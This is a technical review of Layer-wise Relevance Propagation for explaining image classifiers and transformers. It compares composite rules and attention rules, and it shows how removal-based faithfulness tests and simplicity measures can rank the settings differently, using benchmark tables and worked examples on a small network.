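They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection that labels one class per image. They tested CaffeNet, a shallower classifier, on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. VOC photographs can contain several labelled classes, so they made a separate heatmap for each labelled class in an image, about 15,000 in total. Both collections include bounding boxes, rectangles that people have drawn around the objects.

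The comparison included LRP-0 in every layer, LRP-alpha-beta in every layer with alpha = 1 or 2, and four composites that used alpha = 1 or 2 in the convolutional layers, with or without the flat rule at the input. The researchers also tried two methods outside the LRP family, Guided Backprop and Pattern Attribution, and LRP-epsilon in every layer, which gave the same results as LRP-0.

Their measure is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's box:

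$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

$R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{tot}}$ are the positive relevance inside the box and in the whole image, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains 60% of the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.6 and $\mu_w$ is 2.4. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the image has a $\mu_w$ of 1. Relevance can easily fall inside a large box by chance, so the weighting gives small objects more influence.

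| Method | VOC, $\mu_w$ | VOC, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, alpha = 2, flat input | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, alpha = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha = 1, flat input | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, alpha = 2 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| LRP-0 everywhere | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
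| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
| Alpha = 2 everywhere | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Alpha = 1 everywhere | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Pattern Attribution | not tested | not tested | 1.591 | 0.698 |
| Even heatmap | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

On VOC, every composite beats every non-composite method on both measures. The ImageNet results are more mixed, although Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly outperform the alternatives on both datasets. On the weighted measure, the two composites with alpha = 1 score practically the same as LRP-alpha-beta with alpha = 2 in every layer. On the unweighted measure, three of the four composites score lower than Guided Backprop and both versions of LRP-alpha-beta. They still lead on objects that cover at most a quarter of the image.

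They also conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning its parameters. This holds on VOC, but on ImageNet, changing alpha from 1 to 2 in the composites with a flat input raises $\mu_w$ by about 0.20, while moving from a single alpha-beta rule to a composite with the same alpha raises it by about 0.10. The effect of each parameter also depends on the other settings and on the network. Adding the flat rule improves the composite with alpha = 2 on both datasets, but with alpha = 1 it lowers the VOC score and leaves the ImageNet score unchanged. Without the flat rule, alpha = 1 is better on VOC and alpha = 2 is better on ImageNet.

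The study illustrates class discrimination with example heatmaps but does not measure it separately. For one photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, the single-rule heatmaps from VGG-16 highlight much the same areas for both classes, while the composites separate the two animals. The VOC scores give indirect numerical support, because many VOC photographs show several classes and a heatmap for one class scores lower if it highlights an object from another. LRP-alpha-beta in every layer scores lower than LRP-0 on VOC, although it scores higher on ImageNet. However, the score does not distinguish this kind of error from relevance on the background. It also ignores negative relevance, so it does not test the claim that composites place negative relevance precisely on features that contradict the class.

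### What good localization leaves open

Localization is evidence of faithfulness only if the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledge that both collections contain some misleading context, and they tested the assumption by covering either the object or the rest of the image with average colours. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the rest did, especially for small objects. This makes the assumption plausible for the average image, but it still fails for exceptions like the horse photographs with the copyright tag, where the less faithful heatmap would get the better localization score.

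$\mu$ also does not show where inside the box the evidence lies. A program that coloured in the bounding box without using the network would get a $\mu$ of 1, the highest possible score. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found a version of this problem in practice. A fixed blob in the centre of the picture beat every real method on two localization measures, because ImageNet objects tend to be large and central.

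The study also tests only two values of alpha, never varies epsilon within a composite, and doesn't include LRP-gamma. Four of the five Zennit presets follow the same pattern as the four composites tested. The exception, EpsilonGammaBox, is the closest to the overview chapter's advice. So the study is good evidence that using a single rule throughout a deep convolutional network is a poor default for locating objects, but much weaker evidence for any particular parameter values.

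### Rules for attention

Language models and many newer image models are transformers, which need additional rules. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Its attention layers compute a weight for each pair of tokens, then use these weights to sum the tokens' values. Unlike the weights in a convolutional network, which are fixed after training, attention weights depend on the input, so an LRP user has to decide whether to assign relevance to them too.

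In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weights as constants. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and all the relevance flows to the values. Layer normalization divides activations by their spread, and they treat that spread as a constant too. Later papers call this approach CP-LRP.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that CP-LRP cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. If a user simply applies LRP-epsilon to both the weights and the values, though, the total relevance doubles. They therefore give half of it to each. The half that reaches the weights must then pass through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into positive weights that sum to one. For this step they derive the rule

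$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the raw score of token *i*, $s_i$ is its attention weight and $R'_i$ is the relevance that has reached that weight. For layer normalization, they keep the treatment from CP-LRP.

Suppose two tokens have values 3 and 5 and attention weights 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 2.4 + 1 = 3.4, and its relevance is also 3.4. CP-LRP assigns 2.4 to the first value and 1 to the second. AttnLRP assigns them 1.2 and 0.5, and assigns the same amounts to the two attention weights. If the raw scores were 1.39 and 0, the softmax rule then assigns −0.22 to the first score and 0 to the second. The negative sign makes sense because more attention to the first token would mean less to the second, whose value is larger, and so would lower the output. But 1.7 units of relevance entered the softmax and −0.22 came out, so the rule absorbed 1.92.

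Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by pointing out that a softmax produces nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero, much as a bias would. When they used either of two earlier methods to force the softmax to conserve relevance, the scores in one example grew to around $10^{15}$, and the heatmaps looked like random noise.

Later work disputes whether relevance should be passed through the softmax. Nishankar and colleagues found that 0.29 of the original relevance survived in their setup with the softmax rule, compared with 0.82 when they held the attention weights constant. They chose constant weights, although the softmax rule located objects better in one standard model. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also favours CP-LRP, because CP-LRP's scores agree better with the effect of removing one token at a time. Achtibat and colleagues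 had found AttnLRP better in a different removal test, which replaces tokens cumulatively in order of relevance. On LLaMa 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50 for film reviews and 10.93 for Wikipedia text, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for CP-LRP (higher is better).

Among the method's other successors, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to a network's individual operations instead of its layers, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that transformer explanations must also account for token positions.

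### Linear layers in transformers: tuned and inherited values

Most of a transformer's weights are in ordinary linear layers, where the choice is again between LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma. For language models, Achtibat and colleagues use LRP-epsilon in all linear layers, with an epsilon small enough to absorb almost no relevance. They say that language-model heatmaps lack visible noise, which is again a judgement by eye, and suggest that the discrete nature of text may be the reason. Their removal tests show that AttnLRP with LRP-epsilon beats other explanation methods, but they report no comparison with LRP-gamma on language models.

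For vision transformers, the researchers did compare several rules for each type of layer, using a removal test. They chose gamma = 0.25 for convolutional layers, gamma = 0.05 for linear layers outside attention, and LRP-epsilon for linear layers inside attention. On ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with LRP-epsilon and 6.06 with LRP-gamma, while full AttnLRP with LRP-gamma scored 6.19. In this model, the choice of rule for the linear layers made far more difference than the new rules for attention. Two larger vision transformers showed the same pattern. Because the researchers chose gamma with the same kind of test that produced these scores, the scores may somewhat overstate the gain from LRP-gamma, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

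| Method | Linear and convolutional layers | Attention weights | Origin of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | LRP-0 | Constant | Nothing to tune |
| AttnLRP, language models | LRP-epsilon | Receive half the relevance | Visual judgement that LRP-gamma is unnecessary |
| AttnLRP, vision transformers | Gamma = 0.25 (convolutional), 0.05 (linear); LRP-epsilon inside attention | Receive half the relevance | Grid search |
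| HiLRP | Gamma = 0.25; 0.05 in the convolutional layers of EfficientViT | Constant | Tuned by its developers |

Much of the later work inherits these choices. Achtibat and colleagues distribute their rules in a library, LXT, which HiLRP uses. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP-epsilon to forecasting models, closely following AttnLRP and citing efficiency and simplicity. Inherited code can differ from the published method. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of CP-LRP used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the blocks between them.

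HiLRP covers vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. Its default is gamma = 0.25, but Nishankar and colleagues had to lower it to 0.05 for the deep convolutional part of one model family, EfficientViT. Achtibat and colleagues had chosen the same two values for the opposite layer types, and they warn that other models may need different values. Nishankar and colleagues also say that the theory does not determine gamma. In two model families, they found that gamma changes the heatmap's appearance without breaking conservation. In one EfficientViT model, it also changes the heatmap's total, which grows far beyond the explained score as gamma approaches zero and recovers only at the largest value they tried.

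## Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

Achtibat and colleagues chose their gamma values for vision transformers with a removal test. Such tests assume that disturbing the most relevant features should damage the prediction, and they measure that damage. The tester chooses what replaces a feature, how much of the input to replace, and in which order. Each choice can change which LRP setting gets the best result.

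### Pixel flipping and region perturbation

Bach and colleagues used an early version of this test on images whose pixels had only two possible values, so they could remove a pixel by flipping it to the other value. Researchers still call the test pixel flipping, although they now apply it to colour photographs as well. It has four steps:

1. Rank the input features by relevance.
2. Put a replacement value, such as black or the average colour, in place of the most relevant feature.
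3. Record the output for the explained class, then move on to the next feature, leaving the earlier ones replaced.
4. Summarize the resulting curve as an area.

A faithful heatmap should produce a curve that falls steeply at the start. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, use the area under the curve, so lower is better. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, use the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), so higher is better:

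$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, and *L* is the total number of replacements. Angle brackets denote the average over all test images. The AOPC is the original score minus the average height of the curve, so both summaries rank heatmaps the same way if the images and the number of steps are the same.

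Replacing one pixel removes little information, because its neighbours usually look much the same. Samek and colleagues therefore replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a method they call region perturbation. They filled each square with random values, because they considered a region highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They replaced the 100 most relevant squares, which cover 15.7% of an image, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. With 5,040 images from each of three collections, this required about five million forward passes per method and collection, so testing a heatmap takes far more computation than producing it.

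LRP had a higher AOPC than two older methods, sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, on all three collections. LRP-epsilon did slightly better than LRP-alpha-beta, but the researchers had not tuned either rule and expected the two to perform similarly after tuning. The experiment therefore supports LRP over the two older methods but provides little evidence about how to set LRP's parameters.

A tester can also remove the least relevant features first. The output should then stay high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. This mainly tests the bottom of the ranking, while removing the most relevant features first mainly tests the top. A related test, insertion, starts from a blank image and adds the most relevant features first. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* that insertion gives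 the same result as least-relevant-first removal when both tests run through the entire image.

### Pixel flipping on the small network

The three-input network from the section on LRP rules computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - 3x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 + 0.5x_3)$, and all its inputs equal 1. Gamma values of 0, 1 and infinity gave three different orders of relevance, so they produce three different curves:

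| Replacement value | Gamma | Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | **6.5** |
| 0 | Infinity | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.35 | 2.45 | **10.8** |
| 0.7 | 1 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.45 | 11.05 |
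| 0.7 | Infinity | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.45 | 12.35 |

Lower sums are better, so gamma = 1 scores best when the replacement value is 0, and gamma = 0 scores best when it is 0.7. In both cases, none of the six possible orders would give a lower sum.

The curves for gamma = 0 and gamma = 1 differ only at the second removal, after $x_1$ has been removed and $h_1$ has switched off. Setting $x_2$ to 0 then removes most of the input to $h_2$, and the output falls to 0.5. Lowering $x_2$ to 0.7 also reduces $h_2$, but it turns $h_1$ back on, because $x_2$ had been suppressing it, and the output rises slightly from 2.5 to 2.6. The gamma that scores better changes when the replacement value passes 0.6. A tester could justify 0 as the absence of a feature and 0.7 as, for example, its average in the training data.

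The removal order matters as well:

| Replacement value | Measure | Gamma = 0 | Gamma = 1 | Infinite gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most relevant first (lower is better) | 8.0 | **6.5** | 8.5 |
| 0 | Least relevant first (higher is better) | **12.0** | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | Most relevant first (lower is better) | **10.8** | 11.05 | 12.35 |
| 0.7 | Least relevant first (higher is better) | **13.4** | 12.95 | 11.65 |

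With a replacement value of 0, the two removal orders select different gammas for the same prediction.

### Measures that use the size of the relevance scores

Pixel flipping uses only the ranking of the relevance scores. In the small network, every gamma between 0.25 and 1.25 yields the same ranking and therefore the same flipping score, although the relevance scores differ. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity also use the magnitudes of the relevance scores.

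Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. The tester fixes a subset size, draws random subsets *S* of that size, sets the features in each subset to a baseline value, and compares the drop in the output with the total relevance of those features:

$$\mu_F = \mathrm{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\right)$$

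The result is 1 if the drops increase perfectly linearly with the summed relevance. Multiplying all the relevance scores by the same positive number does not change the result, so the measure tests only their relative sizes. Gevaert and colleagues describe a nearly identical measure, Sensitivity-n, which they estimate from 100 random subsets. They warn that this sample becomes less representative as images get larger, because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially. To address this, they remove random segments of the image instead of random pixels.

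Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests whether relevance predicts the actual size of the change. It subtracts a random perturbation *I* from the input and takes the average squared error of the prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Big(I^\top R - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

The perturbation can add noise to the whole image or remove a random square. Lower values are better. Gevaert and colleagues first multiply each heatmap by the constant that minimizes its error, so that methods with different scales can be compared.

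In the small network, setting one input at a time to 0 lowers the output by 1 for $x_1$, by −1 for $x_2$ (the output rises) and by 0.5 for $x_3$. Setting two inputs to 0 lowers it by 3 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, by 1.5 for $x_1$ and $x_3$, and by −0.5 for $x_2$ and $x_3$. These drops give the following scores:

| Measure | Gamma = 0 | Gamma = 1 | Infinite gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, one input at a time | **0.87** | −0.11 | −0.84 |
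| Faithfulness correlation, two inputs at a time | 0.74 | **0.91** | 0.25 |
| Infidelity, one input at a time | 3.00 | **2.04** | 3.00 |
| Infidelity with scaling, one input at a time | **0.22** | 0.74 | 0.71 |

LRP-0 assigns 4, −1 and 0.5. These scores have the right signs and order, so they correlate well with the single drops. But they overstate the effect of $x_1$ by 3, and infidelity squares that error, though scaling removes most of it. Either changing the subset size or adding the scaling constant is therefore enough to change which explanation scores best. This example uses only three subsets, but larger networks also contain neurons that switch on or off depending on how many features the tester removes.

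In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that such conflicts arise because the measures test different claims. A user can read a heatmap as a prediction of how the score will change, as a ranking of features, or as a selection of the top few features. Infidelity suits the first reading and pixel flipping the second. On this account, a user who looks only at the brightest parts of a heatmap has little reason to choose gamma by infidelity.

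### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that the altered inputs are unlike the data the network was trained on. A photograph with a hundred squares of noise resembles nothing in the training set, so its score may fall because of the squares themselves rather than what they cover. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this distribution shift a major concern with tests that leave the trained model unchanged.

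Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal in the small network's training data. Then $4x_1 - 3x_2$ always equalled $x_1$, and the data did not constrain how $h_1$ responds when the two inputs differ. Setting only $x_2$ to 0 raises $h_1$ from 1 to 4 and the output to 4.5. This is the network's real response, but to an input unlike any in its training data. Replacing $x_2$ by 0.7 has the same problem to a lesser degree.

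*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes a falling curve both to the loss of the pixels' information and to the unnatural look of an image with isolated replaced pixels. It demonstrates the problem by adding a random-noise case to its comparison of explanation methods. A network can also respond to the replacements as if they were image content. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) give the example of covered patches that push a classifier towards the class "checkerboard".

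This can distort a comparison between methods. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) applies pixel flipping to VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, has by far the steepest initial drop, but its curve then levels off. The review attributes this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that alter a network's prediction without removing the evidence for the class. It reports that LRP and a method based on covering patches do not encounter them.

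The same distortion could affect the choice of gamma. A noisy LRP-0 heatmap has its highest values at scattered pixels, while a heatmap with a larger gamma has them in connected areas. Replacing scattered pixels creates more artificial edges, so LRP-0 may get a steeper curve partly because of those edges. Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by replacing at most 15% of the pixels, but this leaves most of the ranking untested.

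### Retraining on altered images

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), in which the tester removes the most relevant pixels from every image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The new model can learn to ignore the replacement colour, so a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. Bhatt and colleagues cite this work for the finding that many gradient-based explanations fit to noise.

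However, ROAR no longer tests the original model. For the horse classifier, a faithful heatmap would lead ROAR to remove the copyright tag from the training images. The new model would then learn to recognise the horse's body and might be just as accurate, which would make the heatmap look worthless. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it measures which features are informative in the data, while they want to know which ones a given model uses. They add that the replaced areas can still be informative after retraining, because their shape and position may reveal the class.

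The amount of training needed is another obstacle to using ROAR to tune LRP. Testing the 64 settings from the earlier example at five levels of removal would require training 320 models. ROAR can help identify which pixels carry information about a class in general, but it is a poor guide to which gamma best explains an existing network.

### Less visible replacements

Another response, which takes less computation, is to keep the model and make the replacement pixels less conspicuous. Gevaert and colleagues consider three simple options, each with a drawback. Using the dataset's mean colour barely changes pixels that were already close to it and creates sharp edges. Random values destroy more information but add even more artificial detail. Blurring softens the edges but may leave much of the content visible.

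*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) measures how much information is hidden when segments of an image are replaced with solid colours. It compares eight options: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own mean colour. The mean colour hid the least from the classifier, and the gap grew as the segments became smaller, because a patchwork of mean colours is a low-resolution copy of the image.

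*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduces ROAD (remove and debias) in response to earlier tests that gave conflicting rankings and required a lot of computation. ROAD needs no retraining. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the model cannot easily detect the gap. A neighbourhood average works best for small gaps. Blücher and colleagues found that another method that fills gaps from the surrounding pixels produced more believable images when the segments were small.

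Diffusion models, image generators that can fill in a missing area to match the rest, produce the most realistic replacements. But realistic filling can put back what the tester meant to remove. In the small network with $x_1$ and $x_2$ always equal in training, a perfect filling method would set the missing $x_1$ to 1 because $x_2 = 1$. The output would stay at 3.5, and the test would count $x_1$ as irrelevant, although $h_1$ multiplies it by 4. Similarly, a generator given half a dog's face can restore the other half. Crude replacements can instead make the network's output unreliable, and no filling method avoids both problems in every case.

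### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues studied how much the replacement method affects pixel flipping. With replacements from two sources, they obtained these rankings of Integrated Gradients, LRP and saliency (the size of the gradient), best first:

| Source of replacements | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| A random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
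| A diffusion model | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two of the four tests and last in the other two. The researchers then built 40 test setups from five replacement methods, four segment sizes and two versions of ResNet-50, and applied them to 100 ImageNet photographs. The setups produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods when the most relevant segments were removed first, and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. They note that someone promoting a particular method could pick the setup in which it does best.

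They scored each setup by removing segments in random order and measuring the area under the resulting curve, which they call the R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope) score. A high score means that the network still recognises the original class in the altered images, which they take as a sign that its outputs are reliable. Diffusion filling scored highest, while patches from other training images scored low because they conflict with the rest of the picture. The replacement method affected the score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of segments, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the segments.

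A high score can also mean that the replacement hid too little. Filling segments with their own mean colour would probably do well on R-OMS for this reason. The researchers observed a related effect, in which simple replacements got higher scores when segments followed the outlines of objects. They link this to information leaking through the shape of the covered area, as when a grey patch still shows the outline of a dog.

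The random-order area also explains why the two removal orders can disagree. If removing random segments quickly destroys the prediction, a good heatmap can hardly speed up the fall, but it can do much better than chance at delaying it. Least-relevant-first removal then separates good heatmaps from bad ones more clearly. If the network tolerates random removal well, most-relevant-first removal separates them better. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine both orders in the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the area between the two curves:

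$$\mathrm{SRG} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least relevant first}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most relevant first}}$$

AUC is the area under a curve. The random baseline cancels out, and a random heatmap scores zero on average. Across the 40 setups, SRG produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied less across the setups, with a variance of 0.0005 under SRG, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the gains over the random baseline when each removal order was used alone.

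When the replacement value is 0, the difference between the two sums in the small network is 4.0 for both gamma = 0 and gamma = 1, and 0 for infinite gamma. When the replacement value is 0.7, the differences are 2.6, 1.9 and −0.7, respectively. The combined measure therefore replaces a reversal with a tie between gamma = 0 and gamma = 1 at the first value and a narrow lead for gamma = 0 at the second. Infinite gamma ranks last at both values.

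In the study's final comparison, on a standard ResNet-50 with 25 segments per image, LRP had an SRG of 0.35. Shapley values, which require many more forward passes, reached 0.47, while gradient times input scored 0.05. Gradient times input is practically LRP-0 in such a network, so the gap between it and LRP suggests that the choice of rule has a large effect on faithfulness. However, the study compares explanation methods, not values of gamma. Heatmaps for gamma = 0.1 and gamma = 0.25 are much more alike than heatmaps from LRP and Integrated Gradients, so SRG may not rank the gamma settings as consistently. A consistent ranking is also not necessarily correct, and a later section covers tests of whether such measures are reliable.

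### Models that can handle missing features

Another reply to the objection is to use a model that can handle missing parts of an image. Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture. The standard version quickly stopped recognising the correct class when mean-coloured patches covered parts of the image. The other was trained with a more elaborate procedure on heavily altered images, and it still recognised the class with confidence when large parts were missing. It had learned to ignore blank patches, so covering a region with grey comes closer to simply removing it for this network than for the standard one. A replacement value that works well for one model may therefore fail for another with the same architecture.

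A developer can produce this tolerance deliberately by training or fine-tuning a model on partly covered images. This takes a lot of computation, and it answers the objection only if the developer then deploys and explains the new model. If the original model stays in use, the test again measures the behaviour of a different network. However, one model trained on images with random gaps can be used to test every heatmap, while ROAR trains a new model for each explanation method and level of removal.

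Vision transformers allow a more direct solution: a tester can leave out some of the image patches that serve as tokens, which requires no replacement value. Blücher and colleagues found that omitting patches affected a vision transformer's output and intermediate activations much as diffusion filling did. They see this as an argument for diffusion filling. For someone tuning LRP on such a model, it is at least as good an argument for omitting the patches, which takes almost no computation.

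### Removal tests on text

Tests on language models follow the same pattern, with tokens in place of pixels. Two common measures come from DeYoung and colleagues, and Shanklin and colleagues analyse both. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after the tester deletes the selected tokens. Sufficiency is the drop after the tester deletes all the other tokens instead. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For a heatmap, the tester usually selects the *k* tokens with the most relevance, so the order within the selection does not affect either score.

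Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations by faithfulness in the opposite order to the other two measures. The small network provides an example if the tester selects two inputs, sets the removed ones to 0 and uses the raw output instead of a probability. With gamma = 0, the selected inputs are $x_1$ and $x_3$, comprehensiveness is 1.5 and sufficiency is −1. With gamma = 1, the selected inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, comprehensiveness is 3 and sufficiency is 0.5. Gamma = 1 is therefore better on comprehensiveness and gamma = 0 on sufficiency.

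Replacing tokens cumulatively favoured AttnLRP, while removing them one at a time favoured CP-LRP, and this difference may partly explain the dispute over LRP rules for attention. The choice of method also matters in the small network, where removing single inputs gives gamma = 0 the higher correlation, while cumulative removal with the same replacement value gives gamma = 1 the better curve. The attention studies also differ in other ways, so this is only a possible explanation for their disagreement.

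Deleting a token, like painting a square grey, is not a neutral change. Removing the word "not" from a film review may reverse its opinion but leave it fluent, in which case the output changes because the meaning did. Removing a noun can leave a sentence that nobody would write, and the output may then change because the text is malformed.

### Settings to fix and report

A flipping score is hard to interpret without the settings behind it, and published studies differ on nearly all of them:

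| Setting | Samek and colleagues | Gevaert and colleagues | Blücher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Random values | Dataset mean, random values or blur | Five methods, from mean colour to diffusion |
| Unit of removal | Squares of 9 by 9 pixels | Pixels, or about 100 segments | 25 to 5,000 segments |
| Share removed | 15.7% | At most 15% of pixels, or all segments | The whole image |
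| Removal order | Most relevant first | Both | Both |
| Recorded output | Class score | Logit | Probability |

The replacement value has the largest effect, so a user comparing gamma values should try at least two replacements that fail in different ways, such as a fixed colour and a fill based on the surrounding pixels. If the replacement is random, the user should also report the number of repetitions.

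The effect of region size depends on the LRP rule. Suppose the four pixels in one region have relevance 5, −4, 5 and −4, and the four in another have relevance 0.6 each. A test on single pixels removes the two 5s first, but a test on regions averages the scores to 0.5 and 0.6 and removes the second region first. Averaging over large regions therefore hides the noise that LRP-gamma is supposed to reduce. This is acceptable for users who will read heatmaps at the level of object parts, but those who need fine detail should also test smaller regions.

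The number of removal steps determines how much of the ranking is tested. After one removal in the small network, gamma = 0 and gamma = 1 are still tied because both rank $x_1$ first. In the review's comparison on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, stopping early would have favoured Integrated Gradients, whose curve stalled later. Publishing the whole curve lets readers see where methods cross, which they can't see from the area under the curve alone.

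Along with the removal order, the user has to state whether the ranking uses signed relevance or its absolute size. Signed relevance puts evidence against the class last, while absolute size puts strong evidence against it near the top, and removing that evidence can raise the class score. In the comparison by Blücher and colleagues, switching to absolute values raised the SRG for gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19.

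Finally, the recorded output can be the logit (the raw class score) or the probability, which also depends on the other classes. In the earlier example with fur, snout and ears, the dog score was 5 and the cat score was 3. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "dog" is about 0.88. Removing the fur lowers the dog score by 4, the largest drop of the three features, but it lowers the cat score by the same amount, so the probability doesn't change. Removing the snout lowers the dog score by only 3, but the probability falls to 0.02.

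LRP normally starts from the logit, so a test of its heatmaps should usually record the logit too. A user who cares about the choice between two classes can instead explain the difference between their scores, as Maeß and colleagues also describe. With LRP-0, the relevances of fur, snout and ears for the "dog" score minus the "cat" score are 0, 6 and −4, which matches the order of their effects on the probability.

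## Measuring whether people can understand an explanation

Removal tests compare a heatmap with the network's behaviour without anyone having to look at the heatmap, so an LRP setting could do well on every such test and still produce heatmaps that nobody can interpret. Researchers measure understandability by calculating how simple a heatmap is, by calculating how much of it falls on an object that people have marked, or by testing how well people perform a task with its help. Only the task measures understandability directly. Simplicity and overlap are popular substitutes because computers can calculate them almost instantly, but both can favour a misleading heatmap.

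### Simplicity of the heatmap

A few bright spots are easier to take in than thousands of faint ones, so measures of simplicity reward heatmaps that concentrate their relevance. One of them is Shannon entropy. Maeß and colleagues divide the absolute value of each relevance score by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives a set of proportions, and then calculate

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|R_i|}{\sum_j |R_j|}$$

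The entropy is 0 if one feature has all the relevance and $\ln d$ if *d* features have equal shares, so lower values mean a simpler heatmap.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, runs in the opposite direction. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(d)}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d} (2k - d - 1)\, r_{(k)}}{d \sum_{k=1}^{d} r_{(k)}}$$

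A perfectly even heatmap has a Gini index of 0, and one with all its relevance on a single pixel out of many has an index close to 1. The three-input network gives these values:

| Gamma | Relevance of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | Entropy (lower is simpler) | Gini index (higher is simpler) | Flipping to 0 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, −1, 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 8.0 |
| 0.125 | 3, 0, 0.5 | **0.41** | **0.57** | 8.0 |
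| 1 | 1.6, 1.4, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.21 | **6.5** |
| Infinity | 1, 2, 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 8.5 |

Among the three gammas from the flipping tests (0, 1 and infinity), gamma = 0 scores best on both measures, because LRP-0 puts 73% of the absolute relevance on $x_1$. Gamma = 1, which scored best in pixel flipping with a replacement value of 0, has the highest entropy in the table.

A user who searched all values of gamma for the lowest entropy would choose 0.125. The heatmap is simple there only because $x_2$ receives −2 from $h_1$ and +2 from $h_2$, which cancel, so $x_2$ appears irrelevant even though it affects the output through both. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output from 3.5 to 4.5.

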